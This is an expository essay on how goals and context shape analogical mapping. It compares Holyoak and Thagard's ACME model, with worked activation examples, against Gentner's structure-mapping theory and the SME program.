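# Context and Goals in Analogy-Making: How Purposes Shape Which Analogies People Draw

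## What an analogy is and where a purpose can enter it

An analogy is a comparison between two situations that share a pattern of relations, even if the things related look nothing alike. For example, a pressure difference drives water through a pipe much as a voltage drives charge through a wire, so a student who understands plumbing can use it to think about circuits. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) lists teaching, problem-solving, scientific discovery and persuasion among the uses of analogy. Psychologists have used experiments and computer programs to study how people draw analogies. One long dispute is about when in the thinking a person's purpose for the comparison makes a difference.

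The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard gave the example of comparing Nicaragua with Cuba in *Analogical Mapping by Constraint Satisfaction* (1989). Someone forecasting Nicaraguan politics in the 1980s would have looked at Cuba's political history. Rebels there had overthrown a dictator friendly to the United States, the new government had taken Soviet aid, and a single party had ruled ever since. Nicaragua had also had a revolution and Soviet aid, so lasting one-party rule might follow there too. Someone who wanted to know whether sugar cane would grow well in Nicaragua would look instead at Cuba's rainfall, temperature and soil. Very few facts about Cuba, if any, are useful for both purposes.

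Cuba is the *source* here, the better-known case that the analogy draws on, and Nicaragua is the *target*, the less-known case. (Gentner calls the source the "base".) People compare descriptions of the two countries, made up of objects, their properties and the relations between them. Psychologists call such a description a *representation*. The *mapping* is the set of correspondences between the parts of the two representations, and also the process that finds them. Fidel Castro's rebels correspond to the Sandinistas, who took power in Nicaragua in 1979, and Fulgencio Batista, whom Castro drove out, corresponds to Anastasio Somoza. Cuba has one-party rule, and the mapping suggests that Nicaragua may come to have it too. This is a *candidate inference* until somebody checks it against what happened in Nicaragua, where the Sandinistas lost an election in 1990 and gave up power.

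### The steps of an analogy

Holyoak and Thagard, in *The Analogical Mind*, explain the steps one at a time using the example of Aaron, a two-year-old who regularly came to his mother to have his bumps kissed better. While dressing him, she noticed a bruise on her own hand and said that it hurt. Aaron answered, "I kiss it," and she held out her hand.

The mother's complaint first reminded Aaron of his own past injuries, which is *retrieval*. He then mapped his mother, who was now the injured one, to himself in the old situation, and himself to her. From this mapping he inferred that his kiss would ease her pain. If he had made the more obvious match, of his mother to herself, he would have told her to kiss her own hand. He may then have learned a general rule that a kiss from a loved one makes an injury better, though Holyoak and Thagard admit that nobody knows whether he did. Their reading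 also assumes that he did not already have the rule, because a child who had it could have applied it without an analogy.

Other authors divide the process slightly differently. Gentner names three stages, retrieval, mapping and evaluation, and treats drawing candidate inferences as part of mapping. During evaluation, people judge whether the result is structurally coherent, whether it contradicts anything known about the target and, if they have a goal, whether the inferences are relevant to it. Not every analogy involves every stage. A teacher who says that heat flows like water gives the pupils both cases, so they don't need to retrieve either. The divisions matter here because theories differ on the stage at which purpose acts.

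### Why a mapping needs constraints

Suppose that the source and the target each contain *m* predicates (properties or relations, such as "is tropical" or "overthrew") and *n* objects. The first predicate of the source could go with any of the *m* predicates in the target, the next with any of the *m* − 1 that remain, and so on down to the last, which gives *m*! ways of pairing the predicates. The objects pair off in *n*! ways by the same reasoning. Any pairing of the predicates can go together with any pairing of the objects, so there are *m*!*n*! one-to-one mappings. For ten predicates and five objects this is

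10! × 5! = 3,628,800 × 120 = 435,456,000.

Ten predicates would barely describe a bruised hand, and a revolution would need far more. The count also includes only mappings in which every element has a partner, and it grows if some elements can go without one. Aaron answered his mother immediately, so he cannot have gone through the possibilities one by one.

Even with a good mapping, a person has to choose what to carry from the source to the target. Gentner, in *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of*, uses the pair "Lassie rescued Timmy" and "Timmy rescued Fluffy" as an example. Told that Lassie rescued Timmy because she loves him, and that she has beautiful brown eyes, people readily infer that Timmy loves Fluffy, but not that Timmy has brown eyes or four legs. If they copied everything they knew about the source into the target, the analogy would be useless. But Spellman and Holyoak (1996),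 in *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping*, note that filtering too strictly would discard information that might prove useful later, and with it the unexpected insight that makes some analogies worth drawing.

Holyoak and Thagard propose that three kinds of constraint guide how people draw analogies: similarity, structure and purpose. Similarity favours matching things that are alike or similar in meaning. Both of Aaron's situations involved an injury to somebody he loved, and that likeness helped him connect them. But similarity also favoured matching his mother with herself, so it was partly misleading.

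Structure favours a consistent set of one-to-one correspondences. If "Castro's rebels overthrew Batista" corresponds to "the Sandinistas overthrew Somoza", then the rebels should correspond to the Sandinistas and Batista to Somoza, and no other statement in the comparison should contradict this. Matching one relation therefore also matches several objects, which quickly rules out most of the hundreds of millions of possible mappings. Once Aaron matched his mother's injury to his own, for example, he had to match his mother, as the injured person, to himself.

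People's preference for consistent structure is easy to see when an analogy is messy. In January 1991, during the first two days of the counterattack against Iraq, Barbara Spellman and Holyoak asked undergraduates in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler, and then to match President George Bush, the United States and several other countries to counterparts in the Second World War. The United States could correspond to itself, or to Great Britain, which had opposed Hitler before the Americans entered the war. Holyoak and Thagard report that most of the students who knew the basic history either matched the United States with itself and Bush with Franklin Roosevelt, or matched the United States with Great Britain and Bush with Winston Churchill. Pairing the United States with itself and Bush with Churchill would not have been illogical, but students tended to keep a leader and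 his country together.

About 9 per cent of the students broke the one-to-one rule by matching Kuwait with two or more of Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, Spellman and Holyoak report. This is understandable, since Germany had attacked or taken over all three. Because of results like this, Holyoak and Thagard speak of pressures instead of rules. They compare a person drawing an analogy to an architect, who has to balance demands that sometimes agree and sometimes conflict, and who settles on a design that meets none of them completely.

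Finally, purpose favours whatever matters to the reason for drawing the analogy. On Holyoak and Thagard's account, his mother's pain gave Aaron the goal of relieving it, and this goal turned his attention to the injury, so he thought of earlier bumps rather than earlier mornings when she had dressed him. The explanation is plausible, but it covers only the goal's effect on attention and retrieval. It leaves open whether the goal also affected how Aaron matched the two situations once he had them in mind.

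### What "pragmatic" means here

Psychologists who study analogy call this third constraint "pragmatic". Here the word refers to what someone is using the analogy for and the context in which they use it, not to being practical or willing to compromise.

Holyoak stated the idea most boldly in a 1985 chapter, *The Pragmatics of Analogical Transfer*, where he defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". He was interested in problem-solving, so he called a similarity between two problems structural if it affects whether the solver can reach the goal, and surface if it plays no causal part in the solution. By this test, the climate that Cuba and Nicaragua share is a structural similarity for a sugar planter but a surface similarity for someone forecasting an election.

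In *Mechanisms of Analogical Learning*, Gentner (1987) objects to Holyoak's definition using the remark that a 1982 Buick is like a 1983 Buick because you can use it to drive across town. Holyoak's definition makes this an analogy because it involves a goal, but the two cars seem to her just literally alike, with or without a goal. She grants that this may be a disagreement over terminology. Her stronger argument is that plans and goals affect every kind of thinking, including deduction from premises, so they cannot be what makes a piece of thinking an analogy.

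Gentner also read the chapter as giving structure no role in the mapping. Spellman and Holyoak call this a misunderstanding, because the chapter says that several constraints guide people towards an approximate isomorphism, a match that comes close to preserving structure one-to-one. Her reading is understandable, since the passage she quotes makes the line between surface and structural similarity depend on the solver's goal. The disagreement over the chapter matters little now, because the theory that Holyoak published with Thagard in 1989 treats structure and purpose as separate constraints, so the role of each can be examined separately.

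A preference for connected systems of relations is hard to distinguish in practice from a preference for goal-relevant facts. A person solving a problem usually cares about causes, and causal relations also bind a representation into a connected whole. Gentner accepts that the two preferences will often predict the same inference. Holyoak had argued in 1985 that the evidence for her theory could therefore be evidence for his. Gentner replied with an example from the mathematician George Polya, who compared a triangle in a plane with a tetrahedron in space. This analogy has plenty of shared structure and no causes, and a reader can appreciate it without wanting to achieve anything. The example shows that people can draw an analogy from shared structure without having a goal, but it doesn't show that a goal adds nothing when they have one.

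### Goals in the case and goals of the person comparing

To find out whether a goal adds something, we have to be careful about whose goal it is. Hitler and Saddam Hussein both wanted to take over more countries. Someone comparing World War II with the Gulf War may well include both aims in their representations of the wars, and the shared aim then helps match Hitler with Saddam. Spellman and Holyoak call this the static role of a goal, in which the aim is one more fact about each case and affects the mapping as any other shared fact would.

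The Bush administration had a different sort of goal. It encouraged the comparison with the Second World War because it wanted to spur military intervention in the Gulf. Psychologists call this a *processing goal*. It belongs to the people making the comparison and need not appear in a description of either conflict.

To test whether purpose is a constraint of its own, an experiment has to keep both descriptions the same and vary only the processing goal, which is what people are trying to do with the comparison. If they then pair the elements differently, shared content cannot explain it. Earlier experiments by Mary Gick and Holyoak, and by Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh, did not separate purpose from content in this way. They found that people are worse at transferring a solution between two problems if the problems have different goals or set different limits on what counts as a solution. Such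 problems also have less in common, so a theory that recognised only similarity and structure would predict the same drop.

Even this would not show which step the purpose had affected. Many studies count how often people solve the target problem, but a person might form the same mapping under every goal and only use it differently afterwards. Spellman and Holyoak therefore recommend asking people directly which element corresponds to which. Giving them both cases on paper removes any effect on retrieval. It is harder to rule out that a purpose changes the mapping only by changing what goes into it. For example, an official deciding whether to intervene in the Gulf might drop everything non-military about the Second World War before matching the two cases.

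Gentner's theory allows for this. Goals shape the representations beforehand and help to select among the results afterwards, while the matching itself follows shared structure alone. Holyoak and Thagard hold that purpose is also one of the pressures on the matching itself, so that "differing goals can lead to different mappings", as Holyoak wrote in a 1985 chapter. The Nicaragua example fits both accounts equally well, so it can't show whether purpose acts during the mapping or only before and after it. A forecaster and a sugar planter might weigh the same facts about Cuba differently as they match them, or they might start with different facts.

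## Holyoak and Thagard's model: purpose as a pressure on the mapping

In 1989, Holyoak and Thagard built a computer program that specifies what purpose, as a "pressure" on the matching, acts on and how strongly. The program, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine (ACME), handles only mapping, while a companion program, ARCS, handles retrieval. ACME takes two cases that a person has written out for it and works out which parts correspond. Similarity, structure and purpose all affect the result at the same time, through the same arithmetic.

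### From statements to a network

ACME works on statements in predicate logic, a notation that puts the relation first and then lists the things related in a fixed order. Holyoak and Thagard explain the program with a cut-down version of the Gulf War analogy:

- Target: president of (Saddam, Iraq); invade (Iraq, Kuwait)
- Source: führer of (Hitler, Germany); occupy (Germany, Austria)

The program pairs each statement in the target with every statement in the source that relates the same number of things. For each correspondence that a pair implies, it builds a *unit*, a node in a network. Each unit has an *activation*, a number that measures how strongly the program accepts that correspondence. Pairing "president of" with "führer of" gives three units: president of = führer of, Saddam = Hitler, and Iraq = Germany. Pairing "president of" with "occupy" gives three less sensible ones: president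 of = occupy, Saddam = Germany, and Iraq = Austria.

Four pairs of statements with three units each would make twelve units, but Iraq = Germany comes up twice, so there are eleven. (The full program also builds a unit for each pair of whole statements.) ACME builds no unit for Saddam = Austria, because the two never fill the same position in a statement. It also never pairs an object with a predicate, which is an absolute rule, whereas one-to-one mapping and structural consistency are only pressures.

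Working with single correspondences also avoids the combinatorial explosion. Ten predicates and five objects allow more than 435 million one-to-one mappings, but at most 10² + 5² = 125 single correspondences. ACME lets these correspondences compete and derives the mapping from the outcome, without ever listing the possible mappings.

ACME places an excitatory link between units that come from the same pair of statements, because they are consistent with each other. Through this link, an active unit raises the other's activation. ACME places an inhibitory link between units that would give one element two different partners, such as Iraq = Germany and Iraq = Hitler, so that an active unit lowers the other's activation.

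In the example, Iraq = Germany has excitatory links to four units, because two pairs of statements imply it, while no other unit has more than two. If the statements were paired the other way round, "president of" with "occupy" and "invade" with "führer of", Iraq would match Austria in one pair and Hitler in the other. The structure therefore favours the obvious mapping, even if the program has no information about what presidents or invasions are.

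Similarity and purpose enter the network through two special units that stay fully active throughout. The semantic unit has excitatory links to pairs of predicates with similar meanings, and the closer the meanings, the stronger the link. It supports president of = führer of but not president of = occupy. The pragmatic unit has links to the correspondences that matter to the analogy's purpose. Holyoak and Thagard say that if somebody draws the analogy to show that Saddam is evil like Hitler, the pragmatic unit should support Saddam = Hitler.

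That link makes little difference in a network this small, because structure and similarity already favour the same match. Purpose can change a mapping only when the other two constraints don't strongly favour one match over another.

### How the network settles

Every ordinary unit starts with an activation near zero. The program then updates all of them together, cycle after cycle, until the numbers stop changing. The philosopher Eric Steinhart (1994), in *Beyond Proportional Analogy*, sets out the rule that ACME uses. The activation of unit *j* on the next cycle is

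*a*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = *a*ⱼ(*t*)(1 − *d*) + *E*ⱼ(max − *a*ⱼ(*t*)) + *I*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ(*t*) − min)

where

- *a*ⱼ(*t*) is the activation of unit *j* on cycle *t*;
- *d* is the decay rate, the share of its activation that a unit loses on each cycle;
- *E*ⱼ is the total excitation reaching the unit: for each excitatory link, the weight of the link times the activation of the unit at the other end, all added up;
- *I*ⱼ is the total inhibition, which ACME calculates in the same way from the inhibitory links, so it is zero or negative;
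- max and min are the highest and lowest activations a unit can have, 1 and −1.

ACME treats a negative activation as zero when it calculates *E* and *I* for neighbouring units, so a unit whose activation has fallen below zero no longer inhibits its rivals. The two brackets at the end keep activations within bounds, because excitation has less effect on a unit near 1 and inhibition has less effect on a unit near −1. When the network has settled, ACME matches each element with the partner whose unit has the highest activation.

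These are the default values in the 1989 paper:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Excitatory link between consistent units | .1 |
| Inhibitory link between rival units | −.2 |
| Decay | .1 |
| Support for an IMPORTANT element | .1 |
| Support for a PRESUMED correspondence | .3 |

If several pairs of statements imply the same excitatory link, ACME multiplies .1 by the number of pairs.

### Three ways to tell ACME what the analogy is for

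The last two rows of the table list labels that the program's user can attach. IMPORTANT goes on a single element, such as Iraq. The pragmatic unit then adds .1 of support to every correspondence that involves Iraq, whether with Germany, Austria or Hitler. The label marks finding a partner for Iraq as important without favoring any particular partner.

PRESUMED marks a correspondence, such as Saddam = Hitler, and adds .3 of support to the unit for that correspondence alone. It suits the instruction Spellman and Holyoak gave their students in 1991, which was to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and fill in the rest of the analogy.

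A presumption may have nothing to do with a purpose, though. Hummel and Holyoak (1992), in *Indirect Analogical Mapping*, call this constraint pragmatic centrality and describe it as two preferences, one for elements that matter to reaching a goal and one for correspondences that people can presume from what they already know. Somebody might presume that Saddam corresponds to Hitler because a newspaper said so, and then use the analogy for any purpose. So there is less reason to treat the label for presumed correspondences as representing purpose, even though it has the larger effect.

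The third way is to put a question into the target. Holyoak and Thagard explain such queries with two stock market crashes. On 19 October 1987 share prices in New York fell by more than a fifth, and people immediately thought of the crash of 1929. If someone wants to know what the new crash will lead to, the description of 1987 can include a statement such as cause (crash of 1987, ?what), where the variable ?what stands for the unknown result. If the source contains cause (crash of 1929, depression), then matching the two cause relations and the two crashes also matches ?what with the depression, which becomes the candidate answer. That answer would have been wrong, since no depression followed the 1987 crash. An investor who asked what had caused the crash would put the variable in the first position and look for its match among the events before the crash of 1929.

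Queries fit the ordinary idea of a purpose well, because people often draw an analogy to answer a question. But they are poor evidence in the dispute with Gentner, because a question changes the description of the target, and she already accepts that goals do that before the matching begins. IMPORTANT is the clearest case of purpose acting on the matching itself, because it leaves both descriptions unchanged.

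### What the labels do to two rivals

The effect of each label is easiest to see in a network with only two units. Suppose the United States of 1991 could correspond either to the United States of the Second World War or to Great Britain. Each unit represents one of these competing correspondences, so an inhibitory link of −.2 joins them. Each also receives a constant .1 of excitation from elsewhere. The .1 is invented, but the rule and the weights are ACME's.

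With no labels, both units follow the same path from zero: .10, .16, .19, .21 and so on. They stop when the gains and losses cancel out. If *a* is their common activation, this happens when

−.1*a* + .1(1 − *a*) − .2*a*(*a* + 1) = 0,

which simplifies to *a*² + 2*a* − .5 = 0 and gives *a* ≈ .22. Neither correspondence wins.

Labeling the United States of 1991 IMPORTANT raises the excitation of each unit from .1 to .2, because both units involve it. The equation becomes *a*² + 2.5*a* − 1 = 0, and both units settle at about .35. The label strengthens both correspondences equally, so the program still has no basis for choosing between them.

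Labelling one correspondence PRESUMED gives a very different result. If the match with Great Britain is labelled, its unit gets .4 of excitation, while the unit for the match with the wartime United States still gets .1. The Great Britain unit settles at .80, and the United States unit falls to about −.17.

PRESUMED is only a pressure, because enough evidence for the rival will cancel it. If the rival also received .4 of support, say from several statements about American arms supplies, the two would tie at .50. With .5 of support, the rival would win by .59 to .46. This is what Holyoak and Thagard mean when they call the constraint soft. A purpose makes some correspondences easier to accept, but it doesn't guarantee the mapping a person wants.

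In a network like this, marking an element as IMPORTANT can make its mapping less decided, which we wouldn't expect a purpose to do. Suppose the United States of 1991 matches the wartime United States slightly better than Great Britain because it is the same country, so the first match gets .12 of support and the second gets .10. Without labels, this small difference is decisive, and the units settle at .55 and −.03. If the United States of 1991 is IMPORTANT, they settle at .42 and .30. The match with the wartime United States still leads, but the match with Great Britain is now clearly positive because the extra support has helped it withstand the inhibition.

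Larger networks may behave differently, but Holyoak was not satisfied with this part of ACME. Hummel and Holyoak report that their later model gives more intuitive mappings than ACME when some elements matter more than others. *An Inhibitory Mechanism for Goal-Directed Analogical Mapping* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1993) proposed making goals work through inhibition.

### How an important relation can choose between objects

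IMPORTANT works better when the user attaches it to a relation or a property instead of the object whose match is in doubt. One application in the 1989 paper where purpose affects the result is an argument about the Contras, the rebels the Reagan administration supported against Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Americans disagreed bitterly about what sort of people the Contras were, so it mattered a good deal whom a speaker compared them with.

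A much smaller, invented network on the same subject shows how purpose can determine which mapping is chosen. The target contains two facts about the Contras: they fought a government that Moscow supported, and they attacked civilians. The source contains the Hungarians who rose up in 1956, who also fought a government that Moscow supported, and a guerrilla band that also attacked civilians. The Contras could correspond to either group.

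This takes four units. One matches "fought a Moscow-backed government" in the two cases, and has an excitatory link of .1 to Contras = Hungarians. Another matches "attacked civilians" in the two cases, and has the same kind of link to Contras = guerrillas. The two object units inhibit each other with a weight of −.2. Each of the first two units also gets .1 from the semantic unit, because the predicates are identical. (ACME would build further units matching each predicate with the other one, but they would have no such support, and leaving them out keeps the arithmetic short.)

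With equal starting values and no labels, Contras = Hungarians and Contras = guerrillas both settle at .14. Any small difference between the two sides would break the tie.

A speaker who wants Congress to send the Contras money cares about the struggle against Moscow. Suppose, then, that the user labels "fought a Moscow-backed government" IMPORTANT. The unit for that predicate gets .2 of outside support and becomes more active. It passes more excitation to Contras = Hungarians, which inhibits Contras = guerrillas. Contras = Hungarians settles at .41 and Contras = guerrillas at −.14, so the model maps the Contras to the Hungarians.

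An opponent of the aid would label "attacked civilians" IMPORTANT, which would reverse the result and match the Contras to the guerrillas. Neither speaker presumes an answer. They have the same four facts and differ only in which fact matters to them.

This is the kind of effect Holyoak and Thagard need for their side of the dispute, because the mapping changes while the descriptions stay the same. Labelling the Contras themselves would not have helped, because a shared object supports its rival correspondences equally. Each relation, however, has its own objects, and structural consistency passes the extra support on to them.

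### Who decides what is important?

In each of these runs, someone outside the program had to decide that fighting Moscow mattered to one speaker and attacks on civilians to the other. ACME has no statement of the speaker's goal from which it could work this out. Instead, it receives a label that already marks which facts about a case are relevant to that goal, and identifying those facts looks like the hardest part of the problem.

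Holyoak and Thagard call purpose an external constraint, meaning that it enters the model from outside the network of correspondences. In Aaron's case, ACME would begin only after his mother's pain had drawn his attention to her injury. This is a reasonable division of labour for a theory of mapping, since nobody expects a single program to model all of a person's thinking. But it means that ACME can show only what follows once some facts count as important, not how people come to see them that way.

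Holyoak and Thagard's program doesn't discover similarity either. A person has to supply the degrees of similarity along with the statements themselves. This is a bigger problem for purpose than for similarity, because purpose changes from one use of an analogy to the next. A list of words with similar meanings could serve for many analogies, but a list of what is important about Cuba would have to change if the sugar planter were using the analogy instead of the forecaster.

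### How much depends on the coding

The person who writes the statements can also write them in many ways, and small choices can affect the result. Suppose the coder had written "president (Saddam)" in the Gulf War example instead of "president of (Saddam, Iraq)". ACME pairs only statements that relate the same number of things, so it could not pair this statement with "führer of (Hitler, Germany)". It would never build a unit for Saddam = Hitler, so purpose could not support that correspondence.

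Repetition also strengthens a link, because ACME multiplies the link's weight by the number of statement pairs that imply it. If a coder adds "commands (Saddam, Iraq)" to the target and "commands (Hitler, Germany)" to the source, the number of pairs implying the link between Saddam = Hitler and Iraq = Germany rises from one to four, and the link's weight rises from .1 to .4. The theory has no rule for deciding whether being president and being in command are one fact or two.

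Steinhart objects that ACME builds too many units and connections. In one of his examples, the source has three statements: a mother produces a baby, a mother contains a womb, and a womb contains a baby. The target has three matching statements about Theaetetus, the young man in Plato's dialogue, whose mind contains an idea that he produces. From these six statements, ACME builds 20 units with 170 connections, counting each direction separately. Some of these units match the womb with Theaetetus and the baby with his mind. Steinhart calls such matches invalid because they ignore the order in which one thing contains another, and he argues that they interfere with the coherent ones.

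He argues that purpose in ACME can only strengthen or weaken correspondences that the program has built by brute force. In his own program, NETMET, purpose and context also help determine which relations to follow when building the network, and how far. For example, someone comparing two machines to find a faulty part would follow the relation between parts and wholes through many levels, while someone comparing their prices might not follow it at all.

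Steinhart is right that ACME wastes computation on matches no person would consider. But Holyoak and Thagard let the program pair unlikely predicates so that it could find correspondences between things nobody had seen as related. A program that followed only relations already marked as relevant might miss these. Steinhart's proposal also requires a way to decide which relations are relevant, and requires it earlier in the process than ACME does. It gives purpose a larger role without explaining where the relevance comes from.

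Copycat's designers, including Melanie Mitchell in 1993, criticised ACME's approach on different grounds. Copycat is a rival program that solves analogies between strings of letters. It builds its descriptions of the strings while matching them, so it doesn't need to be given finished ones. Burns and Holyoak (1994) responded by trying to get ACME to solve letter-string problems like Copycat's.

This was a fair test of whether soft constraints could handle such analogies. But it could not fully answer a complaint about ready-made descriptions, because Burns and Holyoak still had to code the strings in predicate logic, using statements such as "B is the successor of A." Whoever writes that statement has already noticed that alphabetical order is the relevant relation between the two letters.

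### What a successful run can prove

Holyoak and Thagard tested ACME on dozens of analogies, and it often behaved as people do. When given a fuller description of the Gulf War and the Second World War, it tended to settle on one of the two patterns that most students had given, matching Bush and the United States with a leader and that leader's own country. It sometimes matched Kuwait with both Austria and Poland, as some students did. It could also reproduce how a processing goal resolved an ambiguous mapping in an experiment by Spellman and Holyoak.

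The match on Kuwait is good evidence for soft constraints over strict ones, because a program that enforced one-to-one mapping could not have produced it. The other results show only that a network of this kind can produce the human answers, given suitable descriptions and labels, not that people's minds contain anything like it.

Hummel and Holyoak addressed this last problem. A unit such as Iraq = Germany exists only for the sake of one analogy and has no obvious use in the rest of a person's thinking. They write that if such units are only a convenient notation, it is unclear how correspondences would compete without them. In their own model, which has no such units, mapping is a kind of guided retrieval. Activating part of a source statement activates any target statements that share predicates with it, and the program gradually strengthens connections between the parts that are active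 together.

By 1997 Holyoak and Thagard were saying that no program of the time, including ACME, was definitive, since people use analogies with far more richness and flexibility. They kept the theory, noting that the newer models still combined similarity, structure and purpose. They thought this combination was what mattered, however a program implemented it. This is a fair reply to doubts about the units, but it makes the theory harder to test with programs, because a failure can always be blamed on the implementation rather than the three constraints.

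Even the Contras network, where purpose clearly acts during the matching, has a rival explanation. Suppose the speaker who wants the aid sent leaves out the attacks on civilians when describing the Contras, and no label is used. If the same four-unit network is run without that fact, nothing supports the match with the guerrillas, and the Contras correspond to the Hungarians again, with an activation of .37 instead of .41. The speaker's purpose has changed the mapping, but only by changing the description before the matching began.

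## Gentner's model: purpose before and after the mapping

According to Gentner's *structure-mapping theory*, purpose always acts from outside the matching, as it did in the last run of the Contras network. The matching depends only on the structure of the two descriptions.

Gentner (1983) set out the theory in *Structure-Mapping* using the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. A description of the solar system contains *attributes*, which concern one thing (the sun is yellow), and *relations*, which concern two or more (a planet revolves around the sun). It can also contain *higher-order relations*, which connect whole statements. For example, "causes" connects the statement that the sun attracts the planet with the statement that the planet revolves around the sun.

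On this account, people ignore the attributes, so they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow. They try to keep the relations and prefer those that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this preference *systematicity*.

Systematicity explains why some relations carry over and others don't. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass belongs to the analogy with the atom. Gentner points to the equations for the planet's motion:

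*F* = *Gm*ₛ*m*ₚ/*R*² = *m*ₚ*a*ₚ = *m*ₛ*a*ₛ

Here *F* is the force between sun and planet, *G* is the gravitational constant, *R* is the distance between them, and *m* and *a* are the mass and acceleration of each. These quantities constrain one another. If the attraction weakened, for example, the planet would move farther away. Temperature isn't in the equations, so "hotter than" remains an isolated fact. The equations for the atom have the same form, except that the force depends on electric charges instead of masses. Gentner assumes that people often need only a rough sense of how force, mass and motion depend on each other, not the algebra.

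### Why the matching ignores goals

Gentner argues against the seemingly simpler idea that people carry over whatever is useful. In one example, a teacher might use the analogy "heat is like water" to explain why a warm house cools in winter. If the pupil knows that a vessel of water has a lid and that a punctured vessel leaks, the second fact is clearly the one to carry over. But a rule that selected causal facts would exclude analogies that have nothing to do with causes. A rule that selected "appropriate" facts would be vague, and also wrong, because people can understand an analogy whose message is inappropriate.

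She compares this with grammar. A reader can work out what "Man bites dog" means before deciding whether to believe it. If people could map only what they already found plausible, they could never learn anything new from an analogy.

Another reason is generality. In *Mechanisms of Analogical Learning*, Gentner argues that one matching process can serve explanation, metaphor and problem-solving, with goals added from outside when there are any. For example, the poet A. E. Housman remarked that he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat. To understand him, a reader matches the poet with the terrier and poetry with the rat, and sees that the poet is related to poetry as the terrier is to the rat. A student does much the same with the atom and the solar system, although the reader has no problem to solve.

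She also wants to allow for discoveries. The mathematician Henri Poincaré set out to prove a theorem and instead found a class of functions that disproved it. Gentner argues that he could not have found them if his goal had determined which matches he could make. This is a good argument against a process that accepts only goal-relevant matches, but a weaker one against Holyoak and Thagard's soft pressure, which strong structural evidence can overcome.

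### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus wrote the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that implements the theory. Gentner shows how it works by giving it a fuller version of the comparison between heat and water.

In the source, a pipe joins a beaker to a vial, and water flows from the beaker to the vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. The description also includes irrelevant facts: the beaker is clear and wider than the vial, and the water is a liquid with a flat top. In the target, a metal bar joins hot coffee to an ice cube. The coffee's temperature is greater than the ice cube's, and heat flows from the coffee to the ice. The coffee is also a liquid with a flat top. The target's description doesn't include the cause of the heat flow.

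SME begins with local matches, pairing each relation in the source with any relation of the same name in the target. It then pairs the things those relations connect. The source contains "greater than" twice, so one match pairs pressure with temperature and another pairs diameter with temperature. Matching the two "flow" statements pairs the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice, the water with the heat, and the pipe with the bar. In this demonstration SME also matches attributes, so it matches "the water is liquid" with "the coffee is liquid", which pairs the water with the coffee.

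These matches can't all be right, because temperature would correspond to both pressure and diameter, and water to both heat and coffee. SME therefore gathers the local matches into small clusters that satisfy one-to-one mapping and structural consistency. It then merges compatible clusters into the largest interpretations it can make. In a 1997 article on analogy and similarity, Gentner and Markman say that SME usually ends up with two or three good interpretations of an analogy.

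Next, SME scores the matches. It implements systematicity by giving a match extra credit if the higher-order relation above it also matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every match earns 1 point and passes half its score down to the matches directly beneath it. If "causes" matches across the two cases, along with the cause and the effect, the three matches score 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4. Three unconnected matches would score only 3.

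SME selects the interpretation that pairs pressure with temperature because the alternatives, based on diameter or on being liquid, contain fewer matches and have less structure. It then searches the source for statements that belong to the matched system but have no counterpart in the target. In the source, the pressure difference *causes* the flow, so SME proposes that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. It produces this candidate inference by completing the pattern, without being given the goal of explaining the heat flow.

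A different target can change the mapping even if the goal stays the same. Gentner keeps the water but replaces the coffee and ice with a marble and a metal ball bearing of equal mass, which differ in how much heat they can hold. The beaker's diameter now matters because a wider beaker holds more water, just as an object with greater heat capacity holds more heat. This example shows why Gentner rejects Holyoak's reading of the theory, which was that the source alone determines what people carry over.

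By 1987 Gentner and her colleagues had tried SME on more than 40 analogies, and its top-ranked interpretation was always the one people prefer. But as with ACME, someone had to write the descriptions. The description of the coffee includes its flat top, which could mislead the program, but leaves out the coffee's price, its taste and who made it, so whoever wrote the description had already removed most of what was irrelevant.

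SME also matches relations only if they are identical. For example, it can't match "the coffee is hotter than the ice" with "one object is colder than another" until some other process rewrites one of them. Gentner defends this requirement partly because people miss analogies too, and partly because she wants to keep the matcher simple. If it could accept loosely similar relations, someone would have to decide how much insight and knowledge of the context to give it.

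SME enforces one-to-one mapping just as strictly, but some of Spellman and Holyoak's students matched Kuwait with several countries. Perhaps these students had found two or three separate interpretations and reported them together. We can't tell from their answers alone whether they did this or held a single mapping that broke the one-to-one rule.

### How goals act outside the matching

In Gentner's scheme, goals have their largest effect before the matching starts. They influence what a person holds in *working memory*, the small amount of information someone is thinking about at a given moment. The contents of working memory affect which past cases come to mind and determine which description of the present case goes into the matching. The sugar planter's matching, for example, would start from soil and rain.

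Gentner notes that this narrowing can help or hurt. The description will favour useful matches if a person is thinking about the problem in the right way, but otherwise it will keep them from finding better ones.

After the matching, people check the results. Relevance to the goal is only one of the checks, and a relevant inference can still be false. Gentner and Markman describe how the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who believed that the sun exerted a power that moved the planets, compared this power to the sun's light. The analogy suggested that something might eclipse the power, as the moon can eclipse sunlight. Kepler decided that this did not happen, and the rejected inference led him to conclude that the power could not be the same thing as light.

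The original SME covers only the matching, the structural score and the candidate inferences. A later addition, pragmatic marking, gives it some information about a goal. Gentner acknowledged in 1987 that much work remained on how plans and goals affect the descriptions and how people compare the results with those goals and plans.

This gap makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can always attribute a changed mapping to a changed description. Gentner and Markman say that to predict the outcome of a comparison, we need to know how the person currently construes the two things, including any effect of their goals. An experimenter would therefore have to determine what the description contained independently of the mapping.

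### The Tams and the robots

It is easier to test whether people follow structure when they have no particular goal. In an early study, Gentner and Cecile Toupin asked children to act out a story again with new animals. In the hardest version, an animal that resembled one character had to play a different character's part. Eight-year-olds still got the plot almost entirely right if the original story included sentences stating its causal or moral point, but did worse without them. These sentences made no significant difference for five-year-olds.

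So connected structure can help people carry out a mapping. But the children were given a plot to transfer and didn't choose which relations belonged to the analogy. *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* (Clement and Gentner, 1989) reports three experiments in which people had that choice. The experiments appeared in a journal in 1991.

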